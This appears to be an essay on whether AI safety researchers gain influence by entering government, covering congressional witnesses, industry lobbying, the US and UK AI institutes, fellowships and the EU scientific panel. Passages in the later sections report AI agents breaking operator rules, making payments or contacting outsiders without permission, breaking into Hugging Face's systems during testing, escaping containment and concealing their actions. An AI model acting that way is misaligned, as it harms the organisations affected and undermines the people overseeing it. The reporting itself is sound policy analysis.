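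Industry's share of the witnesses depends on who counts as industry. Eight witnesses worked only for technology companies. Including those who also had another affiliation brings the total to 11, and adding those who had left the industry brings it to 13, or 62 percent. Leach writes that ten of sixteen participants represented industry, which is almost the same share, though her figures don't match her own list. The category also combines companies with different interests. Three of the eight witnesses ran start-ups and spoke about deepfakes. A strict law might bring customers to a company that sells tools for detecting deepfakes, but it could cost the developer of an image generator money.

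The last hearing, on "Insiders' Perspectives", included William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University, whom Leach lists as formerly in the technology industry. Judging by the title, the subcommittee invited them largely for what they had seen inside companies. Experts can apparently keep the advantage of inside knowledge after they leave a company, at least until that knowledge is out of date.

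Government witnesses do appear when the subject is a government program. In January 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's top science and technology official, testified to a House subcommittee about the administration's AI Action Plan (FedScoop, 2026). He is a political appointee, and the subcommittee was partly asking him to account for the administration's policy.

### What the senators repeated

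Leach argues that senators adopted three ideas from industry: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies' AI promotes American values. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the first hearing that the company hoped its tools would one day help with climate change and cancer, but admitted that its current systems couldn't. At the next hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses. Leach sees this as typical of how senators dropped the companies' qualifications.

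Some of her examples are weaker evidence of industry influence. She quotes NVIDIA's chief scientist saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and the scientist at the third, so Booker can't have picked it up from the scientist's testimony. The most extravagant claim about benefits came from a professor, Stuart Russell, who estimated that human-level AI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion.

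Russell and another academic, Yoshua Bengio, had signed an open letter asking companies to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. They were two of the three witnesses at the second hearing, where Blumenthal said he didn't think a pause would happen. He evidently respected them, but they didn't persuade him that a pause was realistic. They may have done more to persuade him of the danger, since he thought "superhuman AI" might be only a couple of years away.

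Leach looked for ideas that favored industry, and she didn't compare how senators reacted when a company and a professor made the same claim. Her study is therefore much better evidence of who had access than of who changed anyone's mind.

### How companies influence AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews about industry influence with AI policy experts in early 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, and the rest were with people at universities, research organizations, think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers showed the experts a table of ways industry might influence policy and asked which were important.

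| Channel | What companies do | Interviews (out of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold private meetings and host events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influence researchers through funding and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Use their technical or social prestige | 7 |
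| Media capture | Influence news coverage | 7 |
| Information overload | Send officials more information than they can assess | 1 |

Companies have a lot of access to policymakers. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that industry hired 85 percent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. In the same year, senior members of the European Commission held 77 percent of their registered meetings on AI with industry. As with witness lists, these shares don't show anyone's chance of getting a meeting. One interviewee said that elected officials feel they have to meet lobbyists because refusing would seem rude, so a meeting may be weak evidence that the official values the lobbyist's expertise.

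Personal connections matter too. Another interviewee recalled that Microsoft had hired the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. Microsoft was the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI Insight Forum. The aide may have had nothing to do with this, but experience in government can also help a company reach legislators.

Wei and colleagues use the term "regulatory capture" only when industry influence leads to policy against the public interest. Most of their interviewees didn't think US policy on general-purpose AI had reached that point, although many worried about how much influence companies had. They were more afraid of weak rules, or none, than of strict rules that big companies could use to keep out competitors.

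Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, take a more pessimistic view. They identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and searched for them in 100 news articles about the negotiations on the European Union's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. The most common were arguments that regulation stifles innovation, and attempts to avoid or reinterpret existing laws on matters such as privacy and copyright. This is useful evidence that companies try to influence policy in many ways. It can't show how often they succeed, because a search for signs of capture reveals little about cases in which companies asked for something and didn't get it.

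### What companies know

The best argument for listening to companies is that they have information policymakers need. Wei and colleagues agree that industry participation is partly desirable because it gives regulators technical expertise and a better view of what companies are doing. The former congressional staffer recalled a hearing with witnesses from a cryptocurrency exchange, some of whom had worked on cybercrime as senior officials. They mixed expertise with points that suited their employer. A legislator who ignored them because they were biased would have missed that expertise.

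However, companies know more partly because they keep information to themselves. Interviewees complained that OpenAI had published much less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and that developers wouldn't disclose what was in their training data. Academics can't easily fill the gap, because research on large models takes a lot of computing power and many academics depend on companies for it. Company researchers are the best-informed witnesses, but government scientists might know as much if companies let them test their models.

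Companies don't seem to win arguments by overwhelming officials with evidence. Information overload came up in only one interview, and Tran and colleagues found that businesses cite less evidence in comments on AI rules than universities, public bodies and civil society groups do.

Prestige may be more important. In seven of the interviews, experts said companies benefit from their technical or social status. One said executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as out of date and claim that only the people who build AI really understand it. If policymakers believe this, AI is an exception to their usual pattern of rating company experts below professors and officials. A researcher who left an AI company for a government agency might then lose some credibility, even though she'd have less financial interest in AI. But nearly all the interviewees worked outside government, and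 many belonged to groups that compete with companies for legislators' attention. Researchers would need to ask legislators themselves whom they find credible on AI.

### Emails to 7,300 legislators

Policymakers sometimes pay as much attention to a story as to expert information. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who run a research group on AI governance at Purdue University, worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. They describe this preregistered experiment in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023).

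The researchers randomly assigned each legislator to one of six versions of the email. Some versions told a story, some gave neutral facts with a link to a fact sheet, and the control versions only described the think tank. The theme of each version was either economic and technological competition or AI's social and ethical effects. One story was about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. All the emails invited legislators to a webinar about AI. The researchers then recorded whether legislators clicked the links, registered for the webinar or attended it.

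Engagement was 28 percent higher with expert information than in the control group, and 34 percent higher with a story. These are relative increases, so if a hypothetical 10 percent of legislators had responded to the control emails, 12.8 percent would have responded to the expert information and 13.4 percent to the story. A difference of 0.6 points between groups of this size could easily be due to chance, and Schiff and Schiff conclude that the two approaches worked equally well.

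Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states that had done less on AI. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) points out that the legislatures with the least access to information, which may need help most, are therefore harder to reach. Discussions of ethical harms engaged legislators as much as economic arguments did, regardless of party.

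Clicks on a link come closest to measuring access, and they don't show that a legislator believed the information or voted differently. The emails also went out before ChatGPT made AI a common topic in politics, so a basic fact sheet may interest legislators less today.

The same think tank sent every email, so the experiment can't show whether legislators would have paid more attention to a government expert. A follow-up study could send the same fact sheet on behalf of a state agency, a university, a company and a think tank, with about 1,825 legislators in each group. If 10 percent responded to one sender and 12.8 percent to another, the study would have about a three-in-four chance of detecting the difference. The main difficulty would be persuading a real agency and a real company to send identical emails.

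### The government's own AI experts

Britain and the United States both created AI safety institutes in 2023 so that their governments would have AI experts of their own. The American one, originally called the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a technical agency in the Commerce Department. MeriTalk reports that it survived the change from President Biden to President Trump, but with a new mission statement and a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The latest name fits an executive order, described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, that tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications.

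The center's priorities have changed along with its name. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed the center's focus areas as spreading AI through the American economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Safety is not on the list, though some of the center's security work probably covers the same risks.

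Its staff still test advanced models under voluntary agreements with companies. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, many people think the center has some of the best technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead research at OpenAI on making models do what their developers intend. (Transformer is a publication about AI whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports AI safety work.)

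The British body changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in 2025. Transformer reports that it has almost six times the American center's funding and more than three times its staff. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The figures differ because Transformer includes a loan that brings the center's funding this year to about $15 million, while the Associated Press counts only the $10 million that Congress provides. Both imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

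Neither body can order a company to do anything, but the British institute seems to have more influence within its government. It contributes to regulation and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. In safety documents for recent models, OpenAI and Anthropic both listed security weaknesses that the British institute had found, but none that the American center had found. Transformer takes this as a sign that the British testers are better at testing, which is plausible given their resources. But the American center may have found weaknesses that the companies didn't publish, so the documents aren't a fair test of its skill.

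### Inside government but outside the decision

The American center's weak position became clear in 2026, when the Trump administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The center appears to have tested one of the models itself only days before Anthropic took it offline. Chris Fall, then the center's director, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, and later held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials.

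According to Transformer, however, the center's tests seem to have had little effect on the decision. The Commerce Department formally made it, but it resulted from a struggle among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and his former AI adviser David Sacks. The center was also only marginally involved when the administration first delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

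If this account is right, the government's AI experts had access and technical credibility, but officials made little use of their work. Reporters can't see everything that goes into such a decision, and one of the center's findings might have alarmed a cabinet secretary who never mentioned it to anyone outside. Still, an expert who joins the government to influence AI decisions could end up several levels below the people who make them.

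This is partly because no law gives the center's findings a role like that of the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimates. Nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has to listen to the center.

Some legislators want to strengthen the center. A bill called the AI Security and Innovation Act would write its responsibilities into law and raise its funding to $20 million. The bill's text (House Science Committee, 2026) also provides for a study of whether the center should become a separate agency within the Commerce Department and what extra authority it should have. A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million and put the center in charge of licensing independent auditors. The largest developers would have to hire one of these auditors but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations.

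In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as the center's director after four days. Transformer reports that this was partly because the administration disliked Anthropic. Fall replaced him but resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then. Burns's removal suggests that an expert's previous employer can still matter to policymakers after the expert joins the government, and can even lead to the expert's removal.

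In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that this could let the White House change or suppress findings the technology industry doesn't like. Others think that working closely with the White House could bring the center more attention and money. The staff might gain access to the president's advisers but also lose credibility with his opponents, who would have more reason to suspect that the White House had shaped the center's conclusions.

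### Tests that legislators can't read

In June 2026 the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of AI models. In an executive order that month, the president directed the National Security Agency and other bodies to develop a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. There is good reason to keep some results secret, because a detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could help criminals. But legislators without access to classified material can't learn much from tests whose results are secret.

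Lupia and McCubbins's model of checking gives a sense of what she might lose. Suppose a company says its new model is safe, and a legislator thinks there is only a 40 percent chance that the company shares her interests. She won't be persuaded. If she also expects that a published government test would tell her the truth 30 percent of the time, whatever the company says, the 40 percent becomes

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58.

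This is above one-half, so a company that seems to know its own model can now persuade her, which even an honest company can't do without published tests. This might be one reason OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, although a company could also want a friendly testing body instead of a strict regulator.

At least one senator valued the center's public work. Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Kratsios and the national cyber director on June 26. He called the center's experts a trusted resource for American AI companies and asked the administration to let them publish their research as far as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He particularly praised the center's public comparisons of Chinese and American models and its research on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. So the center had credibility with a member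 of the president's party, at least on a subject where its findings supported his aim of keeping America ahead.

Kratsios told a House subcommittee in January that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources". Congress was asking about the missing reports in August, and the Associated Press reported in November that the center had still not resumed publishing its research. An expert body can therefore have supporters in Congress and the White House and still lose its main way of informing legislators.

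### Warnings about AI agents

The center still produces advice. On October 16, 2026, NIST published ten voluntary practices that the center wrote with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. They are for companies that train or test AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices deal with cases in which an agent breaks its operator's rules or controls without being told to. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which someone attacks a computer system, these cases start with the AI system itself, for example when it contacts outsiders or makes payments without permission.

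Under the practices, companies should limit what agents can reach, expect agents to often find and exploit mistakes in their controls, have a quick way to shut agents down, and confirm that an agent is contained before it resumes work. According to ExecutiveGov, the guidance draws on the center's experience of testing models securely and on feedback from members of a NIST consortium. This is a clear case of use, though companies can ignore the advice.

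Reports of AI agents acting on their own can come from government institutes, nonprofits or the companies themselves. Comparing how policymakers respond to each source would be misleading if the reports describe different events. Suppose a government institute reports in June that an agent attacked a simulated network, and a company reports in August that its agent broke into a real one. If legislators hold a hearing only in August, this may be because a real attack is more serious. The institute's report may also have worried them in June and made them more likely to act on the company's.

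The company would have other advantages unrelated to how much policymakers trust companies in general. It holds the records of what its agent did, so its report can include details that nobody else has. It is also admitting something that could hurt its business, which makes the admission easier to believe. The reports may not be independent, since companies already include the British institute's findings in their own safety documents. A legislator who reacts to a company's report could be reacting partly to the work of government experts.

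Officials had planned guidance of the kind released in October more than a year earlier, so its timing doesn't show that it was a reaction to the growing number of reports about agents. NIST describes the guidance as a step towards a recommendation in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, and the agency held a workshop on managing AI incidents in May 2026. Recent reports may still have sped up the work or changed what went into it.

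## Should AI safety experts enter government to be heard?

An AI safety researcher at a university, a nonprofit or a company may think she should join the government because policymakers would then listen to her. Her argument has five premises:

1. Policymakers give government experts more weight than outside experts.
2. The post causes this, not the kind of person who tends to hold it.
3. The advantage survives a change of government.
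4. She will still be able to say what she knows.
5. She will gain more influence than she could have had outside.

The argument for joining government to be heard can be sound for some posts but not others. An AI safety expert may also have good reasons to join that are unrelated to her credibility.

### The post and the person

Whether government experts get more weight depends on what "weight" means and which job an expert would leave to join government. Government experts fill many of the seats at hearings and supply much of the research that officials use. Policymakers tend to trust them more than company experts and campaigners, but not more than professors, and Cruz couldn't detect any advantage in persuasion. A researcher at an AI company therefore has more reason than a professor to expect that joining government would add credibility, although almost none of this evidence is about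 AI.

Where government experts do get more weight, it may be because agencies attract people who explain things clearly and like working with politicians, not because of the posts themselves. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, a guide from a career advice organization, says politicians don't have time to master every issue and rely heavily on people they trust. It adds that earning this trust depends partly on knowledge and partly on being likeable. This is practical advice, not the result of a study. If it's right, a likeable expert could also earn policymakers' trust while working at a university, and a government title wouldn't do much for an expert they dislike.

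Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, illustrates the difficulty. He testified to the US Senate in 2023 as an academic. He now co-chairs a United Nations panel on AI and sits on another that advises the European Commission. Counting how often policymakers consult members of such panels would overstate the effect of membership, because they would probably consult Bengio anyway.

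Researchers could use difference-in-differences to separate the effect of a government post from the effect of the person's own qualities, comparing the invitations of experts who join the government with those of similar experts who don't. But agencies probably hire AI specialists when legislators are becoming interested in AI, and the two groups might differ in how much they benefit from that interest. A fellowship with more good applicants than places would offer a fairer test. Researchers could compare people who narrowly won a place with people who narrowly missed one, or the program could draw lots among the closest candidates. No one seems to have done either for AI policy.

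### After an election

Governments can lose interest in a subject much faster than an expert can change careers. In 2025, two years after Britain and the United States created their AI safety institutes, US vice president JD Vance told an international AI summit, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety," as Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* recalls. By October 2026, President Trump had called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence a "hoax", according to a Politico report that Uuk (2026) summarizes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

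Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk (2026) summarizes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. When the new Congress meets in January, the House majority and the president will belong to different parties. House committees have invited slightly fewer officials in that situation, especially on the president's priorities, and Trump has made AI one of his.

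The same report cites voter surveys suggesting that concerns about AI and data centers contributed to the Democrats' victory. The new majority may therefore want to hear more about AI safety but be more suspicious of what the administration's experts say. Its committee chairs could invite professors, former officials or experts from nonprofits.

Other government jobs carry different political risks. A senator's aide can lose her job when the senator loses an election, and many committee staff jobs depend on which party has the majority. Experts at a nonpartisan legislative support agency should be better protected because the agency serves both parties. However, Congress closed one such agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995.

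### What she can say, and to whom

An expert at an executive agency usually needs to have her congressional testimony cleared. If the White House relies on voluntary safety commitments and she thinks they are inadequate, she can't expect to say so to a committee in her official capacity. But she doesn't need clearance to talk to her boss, so she can argue bluntly in internal meetings, at least if she isn't afraid of losing her job.

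Experts outside government don't always speak freely either. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay that urges people in AI governance to do more advocacy, claims that many organizations in the field censor themselves. They may worry about losing a funder or sounding extreme to the policymakers they hope to meet.

### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose an expert finds a serious flaw in the way companies contain their AI agents. If she works for a government agency, there is a probability of 0.5 that legislators will give her a hearing, but only 0.4 that she will be free to state the finding. If she works at a university, the probabilities are 0.2 and 1.0. All four numbers are invented. The chance that legislators hear the finding from her is

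P(heard) × P(free to state the finding, if heard),

which is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for the insider and 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.20 for the outsider. The insider is two and a half times as likely to get a hearing, but the restrictions on her speech cancel the whole advantage.

Changing one number at a time breaks the tie:

| Change | Insider | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Insider heard: 0.6 instead of 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
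| Insider heard: 0.4 instead of 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Insider free to speak: 0.6 instead of 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Insider free to speak: 0.2 instead of 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Outsider heard: 0.3 instead of 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Outsider heard: 0.1 instead of 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Outsider free to speak: 0.7 instead of 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The outsider's chance of being heard matters most. Raising it by 0.1 adds 0.10 to her result, while raising the insider's chance by the same amount adds only 0.04, because the insider still can't state the finding most of the time. So an expert whom legislators already consult has much more to lose by joining an agency than one they ignore.

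The insider's freedom to speak also depends on what she has found. Suppose half of her findings are routine and she can state them with probability 0.7, while the other half are alarming and she can state them with probability 0.1. Her average is still 0.4, but she gets a routine finding through with probability 0.35, compared with 0.20 for the outsider, and an alarming one with probability 0.05. If she wants to enter government mainly to warn legislators about something the administration would rather not discuss, the average greatly overstates her chance of doing so.

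A change of government also affects the result. If the insider has a 0.5 chance of being heard under one government and a 0.2 chance under the next, and spends equal time under each, her average result falls to 0.14, even if she remains as free to speak as before.

Finally, someone else may take the government job if she turns it down. If that person would get the finding through with probability 0.15, her joining the agency adds only 0.05. If she leaves a professorship, the university might replace her with someone who works on a different subject, and her leaving would then lose nearly all of the 0.20. These adjustments could easily matter more than the difference a government title makes to her credibility.

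### Reasons to join that don't depend on being believed

Some government experts can do things that outside experts can only recommend. In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models such as the ones behind ChatGPT. On August 29, 2026, less than a month after its enforcement powers began, it sent developers its first formal requests for information. Developers could ignore the same questions from a professor, but Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that these requests are legally binding and that a company can be fined for a misleading answer.

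Officials who draft a rule have a similar advantage, because everyone who comments on the draft is responding to choices the officials have already made, including what to leave out. A specialist who writes a clear definition of a safety incident may influence the law even if no legislator has heard of her.

Access to classified information is another reason to join, particularly now that the US government is developing classified tests of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. An expert with a security clearance can learn things that a professor can't and advise officials who have the same clearance. She can't use what she learns to persuade the public or most legislators' aides, so her access helps only if the officials she advises can act on the information.

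An expert in government who has daily contact with policymakers will be there when a question comes up. 80,000 Hours notes that decisions in Washington often come out of informal conversations rather than formal processes. Even an excellent memo from an outside expert may arrive after the decision has been made.

These advantages depend on the job. The staff of the American AI safety institute worked for the government and still seem to have had little effect on the 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models. Before accepting an offer, an expert could ask who drafts the relevant documents, who attends the meetings where officials finalize them, and how many people would have to approve her advice before it reached those meetings.

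### Fellowships in Congress

Fellowships let specialists work in government without committing to a career there. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit founded in 2022, trains people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year placements (Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2023). A fellow in a senator's office becomes one of the aides other experts try to reach. She can help decide which experts the senator meets, and she doesn't need White House clearance to advise the senator.

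Horizon became controversial in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Horizon's main early funder was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), whose money comes mostly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows, and Politico found that it was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators helping the majority leader with AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. At least two fellows attended a Senate forum on AI that was closed to journalists and the public.

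This is good evidence that a fellowship can provide access quickly. Politico reported less about what the fellows achieved. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licenses for companies that develop advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow in his office who had come directly from OpenAI. His spokesperson wouldn't say whether the fellow was working on the plan. OpenAI's chief executive had also urged Congress to require licenses, so Blumenthal could have gotten the idea without any fellow's help.

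Critics made two main objections. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought the network's emphasis on future catastrophes would distract Congress from harms that AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation. Others saw a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight argued that fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funders have policy interests.

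Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program didn't pursue particular policies, choose fellows for their belief in long-term risks, or direct them to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said it had not actively helped select or place fellows. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Senators' spokespeople said the senators made their own decisions, and one added that senior aides always supervised the fellow.

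Moskovitz's promise reasonably answers the charge of greed. It doesn't answer Stretton, because a funder can want a particular policy without profiting from it, and Open Philanthropy openly wanted Congress to take catastrophic risks seriously. The replies about selection are also incomplete. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview. People with that interest were probably more likely to apply anyway.

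The two sides also disagreed about who would benefit from licensing. Levine argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden the richest companies and help smaller ones that don't build such models. Raji thought only a few companies could meet the requirements, which would protect them from competition. Both could be right, since a rule can cost today's leaders money and still make it harder for others to catch up.

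If fellows only do what senior staff tell them, as the senators' defense of their offices suggests, critics have less to fear, but fellows also have less influence than they might hope. Their actual influence is probably greater than that defense suggests but smaller than critics fear. Open Philanthropy told applicants to expect to help draft legislation and educate members, and an aide who summarizes the evidence for a busy senator has some influence even under close supervision.

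The criticism also shows that a job in Congress doesn't remove an expert's other ties. Fortune (2023) said the network was "covertly wielding influence", and the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* repeated Stretton's objection. "Covertly" is too strong for the placements, since Horizon listed fellows on its website. But David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman, thought paying them through Horizon obscured who was behind the program. A fellow who tells her colleagues from the start who pays her may lose some trust, but probably less than if they learn it from the news.

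Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which argues for donating to Horizon, reports that everyone who had completed the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. This suggests that the fellowship is a good way in for people who want to work in the field. It doesn't show that fellows change policy, or that they needed Horizon to find similar jobs.

### Advising governments without joining one

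Governments can also use outside experts without employing them. After a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, they commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses. Bengio chairs it, independent experts write it, and governments nominate people to an advisory panel. The report summarizes the evidence but doesn't recommend policies, much as the Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills would cost without recommending whether to pass them. That should make the report easier for governments that disagree about regulation to accept. It also makes the report's influence hard to trace, because a government can accept every finding and still decide for itself what to do.

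The United Nations now has a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 experts and is co-chaired by Bengio. On September 21, 2026, it released its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. The brief is about AI agents from OpenAI that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing them. The experts concluded that stopping this incident doesn't guarantee that humans can reliably control AI agents, particularly as they become more capable. They also warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. They didn't predict a severe loss of control, but they didn't treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

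The experts published the brief unedited so that it would be available while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. A scientist at a US agency would have struggled to tell Congress the same things that quickly, especially under a president who calls the most extreme risks a hoax. But governments can ignore the brief, and its publication shows only that the experts had an official platform.

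### Europe's scientific panel

The European Union has gone further by giving outside experts a formal role in enforcing its AI law. On June 1, 2026, the European Commission announced a scientific panel of 60 experts, most of whom work at universities. It appointed them in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms. They may not take instructions from anyone, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains.

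The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the text of the relevant part of the law, the panel can issue one when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at the level of the whole Union, or that the model meets the legal conditions for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure:

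- At least a simple majority of the panel, or 31 members if all 60 seats are filled, must vote for the alert.
- The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, but the two weeks start only when it considers the alert complete.
- If it decides to act, it can demand information from the developer, evaluate the model or request changes. Otherwise it closes the alert.

An alert almost guarantees the panel a hearing, whatever officials think of its members. It is weaker than a Congressional Budget Office cost estimate, because the AI Office only has to consider the alert. An individual expert also has to convince about 30 colleagues to support an alert, so in the invented comparison, her chance of a hearing would depend mostly on the panel's vote.

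Members can also ask a developer for information if at least a third of the panel agrees. The AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it approves, only the members working on that task, normally three, can see the answer, and they must keep confidential material secret. An expert on the panel may therefore learn something important about a model that she can't tell her students, a journalist or her own national parliament. The Commission can dismiss her for disclosing it.

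The alerts haven't played the role that officials planned for them. In July 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission intended to rely on the alerts during the year before its full powers began in August 2026. But it didn't appoint the panel until ten months into that year, and it mentioned no qualified alert when it described the panel's work in November.

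On October 9 the AI Act scientific panel held a special meeting about incidents in which AI systems had escaped their developers' control. Its members then contributed questions to formal requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked the companies about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed afterwards.

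The Commission clearly used the panel's input within five months of the experts' appointment, and most of them kept their university jobs. But it didn't say which questions came from the panel, and its staff might have asked most of them anyway.

The rules for choosing members could also limit the panel's usefulness. At least four-fifths of members must come from EU countries, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, and each of these countries should normally have at least one. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, doubted that every small country had a suitable expert on advanced AI. Zenner (2025) argued in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that the Commission should choose specialists over generalists and include people who test models independently of the companies. The Commission did appoint some independent testers, including Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded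 the testing organization Apollo Research. For a specialist from a small country, the quotas may make the panel one of the easier ways to get an official role.

### Evaluators and auditors

Independent evaluators test AI models without working for the developer or the government. They can help policymakers who don't trust a company's own account, and the AI Office asked developers about independent external evaluations in its first requests. When a regulator asks whether outsiders have tested a model, developers have a reason to allow that testing.

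Evaluators depend on that cooperation. According to a transcript on openparliament.ca, a witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that AI companies had published most of their research until about five years earlier but now released very little about their systems. The witness also said that nothing required independent oversight and that outside experts needed to see how a model was made as well as test it. Even an evaluator who is free to speak may know too little if she sees only what a company chooses to show her.

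If a company pays an evaluator or can end her access, legislators have reason to wonder whether she softened her conclusions. To avoid this, the EU excludes from its scientific panel people who work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. That makes the panel more credible, but it could exclude some of the people with the most direct knowledge of the models. Legislators could avoid part of this conflict of interest by requiring developers to give access and having a public body choose or pay the evaluators. The European Commission can already appoint panel members to evaluate models on its behalf.

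Auditors have a different route to influence if the law requires companies to hire them, because companies then have to give them access whether or not legislators listen to them. Their influence still depends on what happens to their findings. Under the draft Great American AI Act, developers wouldn't have to follow an auditor's recommendations, so auditors might still need a regulator or the public to take an interest.

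### Speaking from outside

The best reason to stay outside government is that an expert can criticize companies and governments in public, including a government's decision to do nothing. On October 13, 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of security incidents. Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) notes that the call came soon after leading American AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, and that the scientists considered voluntary industry commitments insufficient. A federal scientist probably could not have signed that letter on her agency's behalf.

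Bengio signed the letter while serving on the UN and EU panels, so an expert can campaign while holding an advisory role, provided she doesn't reveal confidential information. However, the letter doesn't show that public campaigning works, because the scientists were supporting an idea that Finland, Norway and 20 other countries had already backed, an international body to monitor AI safety.

Public arguments matter most when the government isn't interested. Transformer suggests that AI safety experts should try to increase political interest by making better arguments to decision-makers or a wider audience. An official in an uninterested agency would find this hard to do. If voters' worries about AI did affect the midterms, experts who helped people understand the risks may have influenced Congress's agenda without meeting any legislators, though the surveys can't show that experts caused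 those worries.

Outside experts have to compete with industry lobbyists for policymakers' time, and few of them work as full-time advocates. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* estimates that American AI safety has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and concludes that the next person or dollar would do more good in advocacy. This argument favors advocacy over research but doesn't favor staying outside government, and the ratio of jobs doesn't show which job achieves more. Still, a researcher who feels ignored could spend more time talking to policymakers before deciding she needs a new employer.

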